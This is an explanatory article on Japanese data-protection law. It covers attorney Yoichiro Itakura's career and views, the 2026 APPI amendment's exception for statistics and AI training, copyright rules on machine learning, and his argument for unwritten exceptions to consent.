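# Yoichiro Itakura on AI, data protection and soft law in Japan

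## Itakura's career and the basics of Japanese data-protection law

Yoichiro Itakura (板倉陽一郎) is a Tokyo attorney who works mainly on data protection and, through it, on digital platforms, robots and artificial intelligence. From 2010 to 2012 he served in the government office then responsible for Japan's main privacy statute, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI). He has since advised companies on the APPI, written about it and sat on government panels on data and AI. Many legal questions about AI in Japan are primarily questions about the APPI, such as whether a developer may collect personal information from the web, or whether two companies may pool their customer records to train a model.

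### Training and posts

Itakura graduated from Keio University's Faculty of Policy Management in 2002. In 2004 he received a master's degree from Kyoto University in social informatics, the study of information systems in society. He finished Keio's law school in 2007, joined Hikari Sogoh Law Offices as an attorney in 2008 and became a partner there in April 2016.

Alongside his practice, Itakura holds several visiting and invited research posts. The Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers' *ELSIの観点からディジタル社会の安全と安心を考える* (2026), a flyer for a conference session on generative AI and security, lists them. The first, from April 2017, is in a group that studies AI in society at RIKEN AIP, the AI centre of Japan's national research institute RIKEN. He took up posts at the National Institute of Informatics in 2018, Osaka University's centre for ethical, legal and social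 issues in 2020, the medical AI division of the National Cancer Center's research institute in 2021, and a robotics institute at Waseda University in 2023. At the conference session, on 12 March 2026, he was assigned the standpoint of legal practice.

NII's *Itakura Yoichiro*, his entry in the national database of research grants, gives a rough picture of what he studies. It shows six funded projects, all led by other people, on subjects as varied as cross-border transfers of personal data, the market power of online platforms, and the memory of the Noto earthquake. It also lists 46 publications and talks from 2018 to 2025, including books on data protection in financial institutions and on the use of personnel data, and several talks with the Hitotsubashi University law professor Mayu Terada on foreign privacy bills, including British, Australian and American ones. No title in the list is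 about AI guidelines or AI legislation as such. This is weak evidence about his interests, since the database covers only work tied to particular grants, but it fits the rest of his record, in which AI mostly comes up as a data-protection problem.

Itakura has also served on other government panels, including a justice ministry group on a database of civil judgments, a Children and Families Agency committee on generative AI in childcare and family services, and a working group of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (the communications ministry) on how local governments use AI. The communications ministry's member list, *自治体におけるＡＩの利用に関するワーキンググループ 構成員名簿*, also includes computer scientists, other lawyers and the officials who run IT in cities such as Kobe and Beppu.

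### Nearly three years in government

In his second year as an attorney, Itakura answered a public advertisement from the Consumer Affairs Agency, the central government's consumer-protection body, and he worked there from April 2010 to December 2012. He describes the job in *インハウスレポート* (2024), an essay for the Daini Tokyo Bar Association's magazine, in a series where lawyers recall working inside companies and public bodies.

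The office handled policy on the APPI and began with four people, later five. As its only international officer, Itakura attended every meeting on data protection in which Japan took part: the world conference of privacy commissioners (now the Global Privacy Assembly), the forum of Asia-Pacific privacy authorities, and the working-level meetings of the OECD and of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. He was the first attorney in the post and had never studied abroad. He had to answer every question about how Japan did things, often in meetings with the head of another country's regulator. Because the office was small, he also helped with parliamentary business, briefed legislators, and explained the APPI at meetings around the country. He did not work on amending the Act.

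That last point matters to how he tells the story. Lawyers who draft an amendment, Itakura writes, come back as specialists in that amendment, whereas routine work taught him how ministries think and reach decisions. He values this because it changes what a lawyer can offer. Telling a client that current law does not allow a plan is, in his view, worth nothing by itself. A lawyer who understands officials can propose another way through:

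- a no-action letter, in which a company asks a ministry beforehand whether a planned act would break a rule that the ministry enforces;
- the "grey-zone" procedure, which settles whether a rule covers a planned business at all;
- a regulatory sandbox, meaning a limited trial under official supervision.

He adds approaches to politicians to the list. All of them work only for someone who knows where to press and when.

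The essay is a recollection, written more than a decade later for lawyers who might follow the same path. It frankly advises them, as a career strategy, to choose a post with no predecessor, because they will soon know more about the subject than any other lawyer. It is good evidence of how Itakura understands his own work. He more or less concedes that he was also lucky. Within a few years of his return, Japan had a national identification-number law and a new privacy regulator, the European Union had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and few Japanese attorneys could advise on any of it. His first clients after 2012 were mostly IT companies and manufacturers, but ten years later they came from every sector.

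### Where his views are on record

The following account of Itakura's reading of the law relies mostly on two documents of different kinds. The earlier is his slide deck *個人情報保護法における明文なき違法性阻却事由* (2024), dated 23 December 2024 and prepared for the communications-law section of a study group at the communications ministry. It argues for unwritten exceptions, grounds that make a formally prohibited act lawful although no statute lists them. The slides are terse, but they set out statutory text, court rulings and an argument in order, in his own words. As in the bar essay, his approach is practical, and he advises companies to put his theory before officials through no-action letters and the grey-zone procedure.

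The later document, Itakura's *個人情報保護法第二次3年ごと見直しとデータ利活用関係法制の現状* (2026), records a lecture he gave on 18 February 2026 to businesses belonging to an industry data-protection scheme. JIPDEC, which published it, states in a closing note that it compiled the content of the talk, so the text is a summary rather than a transcript. Because it mixes official policy statements with his comments on them, it is not always clear whose opinion a sentence gives. He was discussing the government's plan for amending the APPI, before there was a bill.

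### What the APPI requires

Parliament passed the APPI in 2003. At first it set the duties of private businesses, while two separate acts covered national bodies and each local government had its own ordinance. A 2021 amendment merged the three acts, set common rules for local governments and put the whole system under one regulator. The Act also binds foreign companies that handle information about people in Japan in order to supply them with goods or services, as PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) explains.

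How much the Act demands of a business depends on the kind of information it holds.

| Category | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | Information about a living person that identifies them, alone or after easy matching with other information | State a purpose and keep to it; acquire the information properly |
| Sensitive information | Personal information such as medical history, creed or criminal record | Get consent before acquiring it |
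| Personal data | Personal information held in a searchable database | Keep it secure; report serious leaks; get consent before giving it to a third party |
| Retained personal data | Personal data that the business has the authority to disclose, correct or delete | Disclose it to the person on request |

A business has more duties for personal data than for personal information, and more still for retained personal data. A recruiter's loose note about an applicant is personal information. Once the recruiter enters it in the applicant database, it becomes personal data, and the rules on leaks and sharing apply as well. Information in any of these categories can be sensitive, because sensitivity depends on its content rather than on how a business stores it.

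A business must specify what it will use personal information for, and it must publish that purpose or notify the person. Article 18 bars it from using the information beyond what that purpose requires without the person's prior consent. A bookshop that collects addresses to send out orders cannot use them to sell insurance unless the customers agree first. The shop does not need consent to collect the addresses, because for ordinary personal information Japanese law requires a declared purpose and proper means of collection, and requires consent only in particular situations.

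Article 20 forbids a business to acquire sensitive information without the person's prior consent, with some exceptions. The ban does not apply if the person, a public body, a research institution or a news organisation has published the information. It also does not apply when a business records a visible trait by looking at or photographing the person, as when a shop's camera films a customer in a wheelchair.

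A business also needs consent under Article 27 to give personal data to a different organisation, which is called third-party provision. It can avoid this requirement by using an opt-out procedure, in which it files a notice with the regulator, makes the details easy to find and stops providing the data if the person objects. Giving data to a contractor who processes it on the business's behalf does not count as third-party provision, but the business must supervise the contractor.

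What counts as consent? The regulator's definition, which Itakura quotes in the slides, is an expression of the person's will to accept that a business will handle their information in the way it has indicated. The business must also have confirmed that it is dealing with the right person. Articles 18, 20 and 27 share a core of written exceptions to it. They cover cases where:

- a law authorises the act;
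- someone's life, body or property needs protection and consent is hard to get;
- public health or the upbringing of children specially requires the act, and consent is again hard to get;
- a public body needs help with its legal tasks and asking for consent would get in the way.

The three articles also have exceptions for academic research, which the 2021 amendment worked out in detail.

Purpose is also decisive in Itakura's *個人情報保護法における公的部門の自主的な匿名加工情報の作成及び提供に関する考察* (2026), a paper on anonymised information, which an organisation has processed so that nobody can identify the person or restore the original. Private businesses may use such information for new purposes without consent. For public bodies, legislators created a scheme in 2016 that relied on companies submitting proposals. By March 2021 it had led to only one delivery of data, when the Japan Housing Finance Agency gave an online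 bank data on about 1.18 million people.

Itakura asks whether a public body may make anonymised information without waiting for a proposal. The regulator's secretariat accepts that it may, if this falls within the purpose for which the body holds the original records. Itakura agrees that making such information can fall within that purpose, whereas Katsuya Uga's commentary on the Act treats it as always outside. But the secretariat allows bodies to do this without a proposal only for one defined class of anonymised information, and rejects every other kind because no provision mentions making it. Itakura finds this inconsistent. If purpose is enough to permit the defined class without a proposal, he reasons, the lack of a special provision cannot be what forbids the rest. He also has a practical reason to want a more permissive rule, since the secretariat's reading makes it hard for national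 university hospitals to offer patient data in anonymised form.

### The regulator and its guidelines

The regulator is the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), which was established by a 2015 amendment and took over the policy work of Itakura's old office. He contrasts that office's five people with the PPC's authorised staff of 221. The PPC publishes guidelines on the Act, gives businesses guidance, and recommends that they correct violations. It can follow a recommendation with an order, and disobeying that order is a crime. It cannot impose administrative fines until the latest amendment takes effect.

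Businesses must report a leak of personal data to the PPC, and normally tell the people affected, if the leak includes sensitive information, exposes people to financial loss through misuse, may result from wrongdoing, or involves more than 1,000 people. They must report a leak of sensitive information however few people it affects. This probably helps to explain why the most common case, according to the record of the February 2026 lecture, is the leak of a single item of sensitive information. The same passage adds that most of the PPC's interventions concern security, that it hardly polices consent or the legitimacy of purposes, and that critics consider this unbalanced by international standards. If that is right, the rules that matter most for AI training are among those the PPC has enforced least.

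Soft law means guidelines and codes that state expected conduct but carry no legal penalty of their own. An organisation that ignores them breaks the law only if it also breaks a binding rule. The PPC's guidelines are a borderline case, because they explain duties under the APPI that are enforceable by orders.

A purer example came from the communications ministry's panel on local governments' use of AI, of which Itakura was a member. Its *自治体におけるAIの利用に関するワーキンググループ報告書（概要）* counts 1,004 local governments that had no guideline on generative AI at the end of 2024, and recommends that the ministry offer a model text for them to adapt. The minutes of the panel's June 2025 meeting, *自治体における AIの利用に関するワーキンググループ（第５回）議事概要* (2025), list Itakura as present and record support for a model text, but they do not name the speakers, so neither they nor his membership shows that he held this view.

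### A statute under constant review

The 2015 amendment also introduced a review of the APPI every three years, which a clause in the 2020 amendment act continues. Itakura says in the bar essay that these reviews give lawyers like him steady work, because each amendment obliges businesses to revise their procedures. In the slides, he says that legislation still lags behind practice despite the regular reviews, and he counts this delay as one reason to recognise unwritten exceptions.

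The second of these reviews led to the amendment of 2026. In February, Itakura expected a bill around May, passage in June or July, and entry into force in April 2027 or April 2028. Parliament passed the amendment on 10 July, and the government promulgated it a week later. According to attorney Masayuki Watanabe's *令和8年改正個人情報保護法* (2026), some parts take effect on 17 January 2027 and the rest on a date the government will fix within two years of promulgation. As of December 2026, businesses still work under the earlier rules.

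## Training AI on personal data and copyrighted works

Under the rules still in force, whether an AI developer may collect a fact about someone's health can depend on who posted it. In his February 2026 lecture, Itakura gave the example of a social media post saying that someone has a cold. A developer may collect the post if that person wrote it, but breaks the law by collecting it if a friend did.

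Both results follow from Article 20(2) of the APPI. In the example, a cold counts as medical history and is therefore sensitive information. A developer can collect it without the person's consent if that person published it, but not if a friend did. The developer may still collect a friend's post that someone has moved to Osaka, because that is ordinary personal information.

Developers gather much of their training text with crawlers, programs that go from page to page and copy what they find. In *AI・機械学習と個人の権利*, Masahiro Kurita (2025), a law professor at Nagoya University, explains that to comply fully, a developer would have to decide whether each passage contained sensitive information, work out whom it concerned, find that person and ask for consent. Kurita considers the cost prohibitive. He also expects harm if developers drop every doubtful passage instead, because the remaining text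 would be skewed.

In June 2023 the PPC sent OpenAI a notice about this problem. It asked the company to:

- take steps to keep sensitive information out of what it collects;
- reduce whatever gets in, as soon as possible after collection;
- delete or de-identify any that it still finds, before turning the text into a training dataset;
- stop collecting from a particular site or third party when the person or the PPC asks, unless it has a good reason to refuse.

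These steps presuppose that a crawler will collect some sensitive information, but no provision of the APPI makes that lawful. Kurita discusses an argument that compares such information to a misdelivered letter, which a business has not "acquired" if it throws it away at once. But he points out that a crawler actively fetches its material and that the notice does not always require deletion. He also cites a practitioner who suggests that the PPC was hinting it would not pursue developers who followed the steps, though such a hint gives developers little to rely on. Kurita calls the notice a kind of soft law and finds it reasonable, but he wanted a statute that would lift the consent requirement for developers who meet set duties.

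Companies that want to pool their records face a different problem under Article 27. Two supermarket chains can each compute statistics from their own customers' purchases, but neither can normally give the other named records to train a joint model unless every customer agrees, even if the finished model contains nothing about any individual customer.

### How the statistics exception works

Under the 2026 amendment, an organisation will be able to collect published sensitive information, or receive personal data from another organisation, without consent if it uses the material only to make statistics or certain AI models. The PPC secretariat's *政令・規則の整備に向けた基本的な考え方（案）について②* (2026), dated 1 October, covers the conditions article by article.

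Under the definition in Article 2(13), the organisation must be making statistics, or an AI model, with the link to specific individuals removed. It must also have systems in place to prevent other uses and unlawful sharing, keep the data secure, stop anyone restoring the original data, and delete what it no longer needs. Because these safeguards are part of the definition, a developer that handles data carelessly does not qualify, even if its model is suitable.

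Under Article 30-2, a developer that wants to crawl public health forums may acquire sensitive information if it is public at the time and the developer needs to handle it for the statistical purpose. The developer must publish its name, a description of what it is developing, and further details that the PPC will specify, in a way that is transparent and easy to search. It may not use the information for any other purpose, or share it except under the exception's own rules for sharing. On these conditions, the developer may collect the friend's post about the cold.

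Pooling requires a written agreement as well. If a hospital gives patient records to a software company that is training a diagnostic model, the two must agree in writing that the hospital provides the records solely for that purpose, and the company may not use them for anything else. Both must publish who is involved and what they are making. The hospital may not include high-risk data that the project does not need and that the hospital could delete without technical difficulty. The PPC also considers it desirable for the parties to check and record which data items the project needs and what safeguards the company has.

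Pooling also covers more than web collection does, because it includes sensitive information that nobody has published. It applies even when the sharing goes beyond the hospital's original purpose in collecting the records. Under Article 35, a patient who objects can ask the hospital to stop providing the data and the company to stop using it or erase it. But the patient first has to come across the published notice and work out that it concerns their own records, since it names the organisations and not the people in the data.

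### Itakura's reading and the enacted text

In the lecture, Itakura commented on the PPC's *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026), a reform policy of 9 January that resulted from a review begun in November 2023. The bill arrived on 7 April, a little sooner than he had forecast, and passed when he had predicted. According to attorney Masayuki Watanabe's *個人情報保護法ニュース No.21* (2026), a lower-house committee approved the bill on 21 May and an upper-house committee on 8 July, two days before the final vote. The amendment is Act No. 56 of 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026).

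His two guesses for entry into force are April 2027 and April 2028. The later date would fit the two-year limit, which ends in July 2028. The earlier one looks too soon, because the PPC was still discussing the principles behind its rules in October 2026. Watanabe's next newsletter, *No.22*, lists parts that start earlier, including provisions on penalties.

Itakura told his audience that the exception was mainly about AI development. Developers would obtain data by crawling the web or by combining what several companies hold. Only firms that planned to do either would have to revise their privacy policies, because the law would oblige them to publish certain details. This may understate the work, since Rijo (2026), in *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data*, reports that draft rules would require each data-sharing deal to be disclosed on a single web page that names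 both parties and that crawlers can read. A general paragraph in a privacy policy would probably not satisfy such a rule.

Itakura could not say in February whether the exception would also cover data sent abroad, which is subject to a separate consent rule in Article 28. The October paper attaches conditions to such transfers, including a system that meets the PPC's standards, a duty to ensure equivalent protection, and publication. Itakura also wondered how the new regime would treat the accepted reading that a business need not list making statistics among its purposes.

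He was mainly unsure which kinds of AI would count as "statistics", and he expected guidelines and published questions and answers to settle this. The enacted definition requires removing the link to specific individuals, but leaves open how to apply that test. A model that forecasts umbrella sales from pooled receipts should pass easily. A chatbot that can repeat a named person's illness from its training text is a much harder case, because part of what it has learned is still linked to that person.

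The PPC has yet to decide much of this. Its rules will specify which kinds of statistics and AI development carry little risk to people's rights, what organisations must publish and how, and what counts as an adequate system for transfers abroad. Guidelines will then give examples, such as cases where a developer "needs" to handle the data.

The committees of the two houses attached resolutions to the bill telling the government how they want it to apply the Act, and the resolutions differ. The lower-house committee warned against reading "statistics" so narrowly that the exception shrinks in practice. On that term, the upper-house committee asked only that the government interpret it properly, taking the GDPR and other foreign laws into account. It also wanted the government to weigh the risk of an AI model identifying someone or inferring sensitive information about them. If the PPC follows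 the upper-house committee on that point, it will have to look at how a model behaves after training, and a developer could not rely only on the fact that a model consists of numbers.

### The dispute over consent

Katsuya Uga, whose APPI commentary Itakura disputes on anonymised information, supports the exception. In *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), an interview with the legal site Business Lawyers on 28 May, while the bill was still before Parliament, he calls it the centrepiece of the deregulation. He says that a developer that crawls the web can hardly keep sensitive information out and that asking each person for consent is unrealistic, so the most conscientious companies hold back under the old rule. The need for consent to share data also holds them back.

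Uga supports the amendment as a whole but has reservations about enforcement. He regrets that business opposition led the PPC to abandon a plan for lawsuits by consumer groups, and he doubts that a regulator with about 240 staff can catch every violation. This problem is more serious for the exception because its central safeguard is a ban on other uses, and misuse would happen inside companies, where the people whose data is used cannot see it.

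According to Watanabe's *No.19* (2026), the main issue in both houses' debates on the bill was whether organisations should be able to obtain and share medical histories, with names and addresses, without consent. FACTA's *「個情法」改悪* (2026) reports that on 27 May the opposition legislator Akira Nagatsuma accused the digital minister of doing whatever businesses told him. It also quotes the Japan Medical Association as calling the plan "extremely dangerous".

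On 17 June the Communist legislator Mikishi Daimon urged the government to regulate AI's human rights violations by law instead of leaving them to companies, as the party's newspaper reported in *ＡＩの人権侵害 規制を* (2026). Two days later some expert witnesses at an upper-house hearing opposed the exception or voiced concern about it, according to the same paper's *「統計特例」に懸念の声* (2026). The newspaper is partisan, but its *個人情報侵害に道* (2026) lists the final votes. The Liberal Democratic Party, Nippon Ishin, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai were among those in favour. The Communists, the Constitutional Democrats, Komeito, Sanseito, Reiwa Shinsengumi and several smaller groups voted against. The paper objects that companies could use data on illness, crime or belief for other purposes, including discriminatory profiling.

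That objection is about misuse, which the Act forbids. Itakura noted in February that using the data for another purpose would be among the violations subject to the new surcharges. The exception lifts the APPI's consent rule, but doctors also have a duty of confidentiality. The upper-house committee asked the PPC to make sensitive information a priority for supervision, and asked for revised medical guidelines that explain how the exception fits with that duty and with research ethics rules.

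Hiromitsu Takagi, a researcher at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, thinks the old rule was based on a mistaken view of what data-protection law is for. In his slides *データ利活用に対する個人情報保護法の支障と解消*, presented to a government panel in January 2025, he argues that the law exists chiefly to ensure that decisions about individuals are based on appropriate data. He gives the example of a lender that sets credit limits by customers' taste in music. He argues that this is unfair even if musical taste correlates with repayment, because it has no rational connection with the ability to repay.

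On this view, limits on sharing and reuse serve that end by preventing data gathered for one kind of decision from being used in another. Where the law guarantees that nobody will use the data to make decisions about the people in it, as with statistics, there is no longer a reason to require consent. Takagi goes further for crawled web text. He argues that these rules should not cover names and pictures scattered through training material at all, because nobody has organised them into records about people.

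France's data-protection regulator, the CNIL, holds that training a model is not statistical processing, because such processing must produce aggregate figures "for themselves", whereas a developer produces a model in order to use it. Takagi's *CNIL's Misunderstanding of “Statistical Purposes” under the GDPR* (2026) replies that people always make statistics in order to use them. A government takes a census to plan roads, and an insurer analyses claims to set its rates.

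Takagi takes the key distinction from a 1997 recommendation of the Council of Europe, a European human-rights organisation. Its explanatory memorandum allows general decisions based on statistics, such as a vaccination campaign, but rules out using the collected data for decisions about the individuals who supplied it. A simple regression reduces many records to a few coefficients, while a neural network reduces them to a great many weights. Takagi considers the two different in complexity but not in kind. He argues that any threat to individuals arises later, when someone applies the model to them, and that regulation should apply at that stage.

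The essay is about European law, but its reasoning would also support Japan's decision to put AI models and statistics under one exception. It is persuasive about decisions but less so about a chatbot that recites someone's illness, because Takagi leaves leaks and re-identification to separate safeguards. His slides show that he and his critics disagree more about the remedy than about the danger. The attorney Ryoji Mori argues that people should have a say when one company gives their data to another to turn into statistics. Takagi accepts that such sharing needs legal control to prevent the data from being passed on again or used for other purposes, but he sees no reason why that control should be consent. The statistics exception largely follows Takagi's approach, though it keeps a right to object afterwards. In his lecture, Itakura explained the exception without arguing for or against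 it.

### Copyright and generative AI services

A developer that copies web pages also copies other people's writing and pictures, which normally requires the copyright owner's permission. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, as amended in 2018, removes this requirement when the purpose is not to let anyone enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in the work. It lists information analysis as an example, and lawmakers had training deep-learning systems in mind from the start. The use must stay within what is necessary and must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. For instance, a developer may not copy a database that its owner sells for analysis.

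Kurita argues that the exemption also does not apply if enjoyment is one of the developer's purposes. He gives the example of someone who retrains an image model on a few dozen pictures so that it will produce similar ones. He thinks the exemption still applies if the aim is merely to imitate an artist's style, because copyright does not protect style, but other scholars disagree.

The test in Article 30-4 is therefore the developer's purpose, whereas Article 20(2) of the APPI depends on the kind of information and who published it. Article 30-4 can allow a developer to copy the wording of the friend's post about a cold for training, even though acquiring the health information in it breaks the APPI. The statistics exception also makes purpose relevant under the APPI, but it imposes publication and safeguarding duties that Article 30-4 does not.

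Kurita had doubted that lawmakers could apply the copyright reasoning to sensitive information. Copying for analysis costs authors little, he explains, because they earn their money from people who want to read or look at their work. Sensitive information has no comparable normal use against which to measure the loss, so an exception for it needs another justification. He looked for one in the duties placed on developers.

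Itakura's February lecture does not cover Article 30-4 or the entry of personal data into generative AI services, so it does not show his views on either. Kurita argues that a user who types another person's private information into a generative AI prompt without permission may invade that person's privacy under civil law. If the service's answers contain private information, the provider may have published that information, whether or not it is true.

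A business that sends customer records to an AI provider may be able to treat the provider as its contractor, in which case the transfer does not count as providing data to a third party. The PPC reports that some contractors have used such data for their own ends, and the amended Act will expressly forbid contractors to handle it beyond what the job requires, except in cases such as emergencies. A provider that trained its own product on a client's records would presumably break this rule.

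Itakura saw a gap in how the present law treats contractors in general. If a shop sends a contractor purchase histories without names, they are still personal data for the shop, which must supervise the contractor. The contractor usually cannot tell whose purchases they are, so for the contractor they are not personal data, and it has almost no duties under the Act. In February he could not tell from the published plans whether the amendment would impose duties on contractors for such data.

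## Using personal data without consent: Itakura's case for unwritten exceptions

The statistics exception does not help a business that needs to use data about a particular person. A bank that sends a customer's money abroad has to pass on the customer's name, and a lawyer who sues someone may have to give that person's address to a court. The APPI can require consent for both acts, and its written exceptions fit them badly. In his December 2024 slides, Itakura argues that such acts can be lawful even when no exception in the Act covers them.

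Itakura concedes that the Act seems to weigh against unwritten exceptions, because it lists its exceptions article by article and the legislature has added to them. The natural conclusion, he writes, is that legislators should consider each further exception individually. But he does not think this rules out unwritten exceptions. Some duties have no written exceptions, such as the duty in Article 32 to publish certain details about retained personal data.

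### The disciplinary-complaint cases

Anyone in Japan may ask a bar association to discipline a lawyer. In 2017 a number of lawyers received such complaints in bulk, and their bar associations gave them the complainants' names and addresses as part of the procedure. The lawyers sued the complainants for damages over complaints they considered unjustified, and filed lists of the names and addresses as evidence. Complainants then sued the lawyers or the bar associations, arguing that the disclosures invaded their privacy and breached the APPI's rule on providing personal data to third parties.

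Itakura examines five rulings from 2021 and 2022, three by the Yokohama District Court and two by the Tokyo High Court. All five rejected the APPI argument in almost the same words. The courts held that the APPI does not directly govern relations between a business and an individual, so a breach of it is not automatically a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages). They added that the disclosures were appropriate and not torts, and so could hardly be called breaches of the APPI either.

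That addition is puzzling because tort law decides whether one person must compensate another, whereas the APPI is a regulatory statute. It is unclear why the answer under one should settle the answer under the other.

Itakura rejects one possible reading of the court decisions, that an act which is not a tort never breaches the APPI, because a tort claim can fail for reasons unrelated to data protection. For example, the claimant may have suffered no damage, or the defendant may have been neither deliberate nor careless. The APPI does not exist to compensate people for damage, so a shop that sells its customer list without consent breaks the law even if no customer loses anything. A breach of a regulatory statute also does not normally depend on fault. When legislators want fault to matter, they write it into the statute, as they did for surcharges on misleading advertising.

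He prefers to interpret the rulings to mean that a justified act is not a breach. On this view, the disclosures were not torts because the lawyers and bar associations had good legal grounds for them, and the same grounds made them lawful under the APPI. The word "appropriate" suggests this reading to him. The Civil Code expressly excuses only self-defence and necessity, but civil courts also excuse acts authorised by law and legitimate business acts, both of which appear in the Penal Code. The particular act must also be appropriate, because belonging to a profession is not enough to excuse it.

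Itakura's reading explains the wording better than the alternative does, but it rests on only a sentence from the courts. They had already held that an APPI breach is not automatically a tort, which answered the complainants without deciding whether there was a breach. The five rulings also share one formula, so they are weaker evidence than if each court had reasoned independently.

### The mayor's piles and the telecommunications guidelines

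Itakura still has to explain how a justification from private law can apply to a regulatory statute. One way is to treat consent under the APPI as a declaration of intention, like agreeing to a contract, and apply the Civil Code's rules to it. He had taken a similar approach in a series of articles on privacy contracts and in their follow-up, *プライバシーに関する契約についての考察（問答編）* (2020), a set of questions and answers. But this works only for consent, because collecting sensitive information is conduct rather than a declaration, and so is most self-defence.

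Itakura therefore turns to a Supreme Court judgment of 8 March 1991 that applied an unwritten justification directly to a public authority. The mayor of Urayasu, then a town, had forcibly removed iron piles without a lawful basis in the Fishing Port Act or the statute on administrative enforcement. The Court held that the mayor did not personally have to repay the public money spent on the work. It called the removal an unavoidable response to an emergency and said that, in light of the purpose of the Civil Code's article on self-defence and necessity, the town should accept the cost.

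According to a commentary Itakura cites, the facts probably did not meet that article's conditions. He infers that the Court recognised a separate, unwritten justification that applies in an emergency when there is no reasonable way to avoid the act. He argues that if this justification is valid in public law, the justifications that already defeat tort claims must certainly be valid there too.

The inference is open to doubt. The Court said the removal could not count as lawful under the two statutes, though it refused to call the spending illegal. An emergency in a harbour also differs greatly from a hospital's routine correspondence about its patients.

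Itakura also relies on guidelines for telecommunications carriers, which the PPC and the communications ministry issued jointly in 2022. Carriers must obey the APPI and also keep communications secret under the Telecommunications Business Act. The guidelines repeat the APPI's exceptions but provide that, regardless of these, a carrier may not use, acquire or share personal information covered by communications secrecy unless the user consents or there is another ground that removes illegality. The official commentary names legitimate business acts, self-defence and necessity among those grounds. A business act qualifies if its purpose is legitimate, the act is necessary for that purpose and the means are appropriate. Keeping call records for billing is an example.

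Itakura concludes that officials already let carriers handle personal information on grounds the APPI does not list. He reasons that if officials accept this for information as closely guarded as call records, they cannot logically refuse it for ordinary personal information.

The guidelines support his argument less than he suggests, though. According to the commentary he quotes, a carrier that has satisfied the rules taken from the APPI still needs consent or a justification, because the records are also subject to communications secrecy. The provision therefore looks like an extra restriction. A justification allows the carrier to depart from the secrecy rule, but it would not necessarily excuse a breach of the APPI.

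### Doctors, lawyers, banks and couriers

Under official guidance from 2017, hospitals can normally assume a patient's implied consent to sharing data when this is necessary for the patient's care, if they display this purpose on their premises. For example, when a clinic asks a patient's previous hospital about an allergy, the patient's silence counts as consent. Itakura would instead treat the exchange as a doctor's legitimate business act, without assuming consent. He predicted that implied consent would soon stop working because the government was considering a rule that a child's legal representative must consent for the child. Katsuya Uga explains that the 2026 amendment introduces such a rule for children under 16. However, a parent's silence might count as consent in place of the child's, so the rule would not necessarily have the effect Itakura predicted.

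Lawyers who file evidence can already argue that they fall under the written exception for protecting life, body or property when consent is hard to obtain. This argument works as long as everyone accepts that litigants can hardly ask their opponents for permission. If the PPC began to require lawyers to try, using the exception would become unrealistic, and Itakura would then rely on the lawyer's legitimate business.

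Banks have trouble with Article 28, the consent rule for data sent abroad. Before a customer consents, the bank must inform them about data protection in the destination country. Itakura considers this practically impossible for remittances, and argues that sending money abroad is about as clear a case of legitimate banking business as there is.

His last, less obvious example concerns postal and delivery companies. The PPC treats them as contractors that handle addresses on the sender's behalf, so they cannot easily use those addresses to make their own deliveries more efficient. Itakura thinks the law should allow this as part of a courier's legitimate or legally authorised business.

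Itakura's justification would allow professionals wide discretion. He cites a 2011 ruling by the Ueda branch of the Nagano District Court, under which a lawyer who follows a client's instructions is normally justified. This does not apply if the instructions are plainly illegal and contrary to public policy, or if the lawyer knows that the result will be unlawful or is grossly negligent about it. He proposes a narrower test for regulated industries such as banking, based on whether the company complies with its regulations and stays within its contract with the customer. He takes this test from another 2011 ruling, in which the Tokyo District Court allowed an internet provider to identify a user whose posts had broken its terms of service.

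The contract test works better for banks than for couriers. A courier's customer is usually the sender, but the address is the recipient's, and the recipient may not have agreed to anything. Neither test would help an ordinary online shop much, since it belongs to neither a profession nor a regulated industry.

### Predictability and European law

A business that relies on an unwritten exception cannot look up its conditions. Shinichi Wada, a law professor whom Itakura quotes, says that courts often have to weigh the interests in each case, so sorting justified acts into types has little point. Itakura replies that some sorting is possible, as his two groups are meant to show. He also expects the conditions to become clearer as businesses put the argument to officials. That may happen eventually, but the first businesses to make the argument would risk being wrong.

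Industry groups proposed a different solution during the review of the APPI. They complained that the narrow exceptions to consent severely obstructed the use of data, and asked for exceptions based on performing a contract or on legitimate interests, both of which exist in the GDPR. Its legitimate-interests provision lets an organisation use data without consent if it has a good reason that the person's own interests do not outweigh.

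Itakura thought the complaint lacked concrete cases. He argued that openly accepting an exception for legitimate business acts would solve much of the problem, including the difficulties of doctors and banks. Even in new legislation, he would rather develop this Japanese doctrine than simply borrow European provisions. He would do so by defining types of justified act, so that businesses can predict the result.

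Mayu Terada, who has often worked with him, replied on the day of the presentation in *板倉陽一郎先生ご発表へのコメント* (2024). She agrees that case law and scholarship are moving towards accepting unwritten exceptions in administrative law, and she reads the telecommunications guidelines much as he does. But she notes that some scholars reject such exceptions, arguing that officials should act only when a statute authorises them and that unwritten grounds would make the rules less clear.

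Her own strict conditions are that there is no time to spare, the act is appropriate by ordinary social standards, and no other means are available. She concludes that the APPI urgently needs written provisions, or at least guidelines that fill the gap. If she means all three conditions to apply every time, most of Itakura's examples fail. A bank has time to ask for consent before it sends money abroad, and a courier planning tomorrow's route faces no emergency. The ministry's study group does not publish its minutes, so the views of its other members are not on record.

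### The 2026 exception for uses that match a person's wishes

The government chose to write a new exception. In March 2025 the PPC proposed to drop the consent requirement where a use is indispensable for performing a contract, or otherwise clearly does not go against the person's wishes. Under the more general test in the PPC's January 2026 policy, a business would not need consent if the circumstances in which it obtained the data make clear that the use is not against the person's wishes and so does not harm their rights or interests. The exception would apply to using information beyond its stated purpose, acquiring sensitive information, and providing data to third parties.

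The PPC's April 2025 summary of opinions on its plans gives the example of a travel company that may need to tell a hotel or an airline that a customer eats only halal food or uses a wheelchair. Such details can be sensitive information, and the customer may be worse off if the company does not pass them on. The summary also records fears that businesses would interpret the phrase "not against the person's wishes" so broadly that consent would mean little, and a request to put precise conditions into binding PPC rules instead of guidelines. Itakura was among the experts who gave their views, but the summary does not attribute individual comments.

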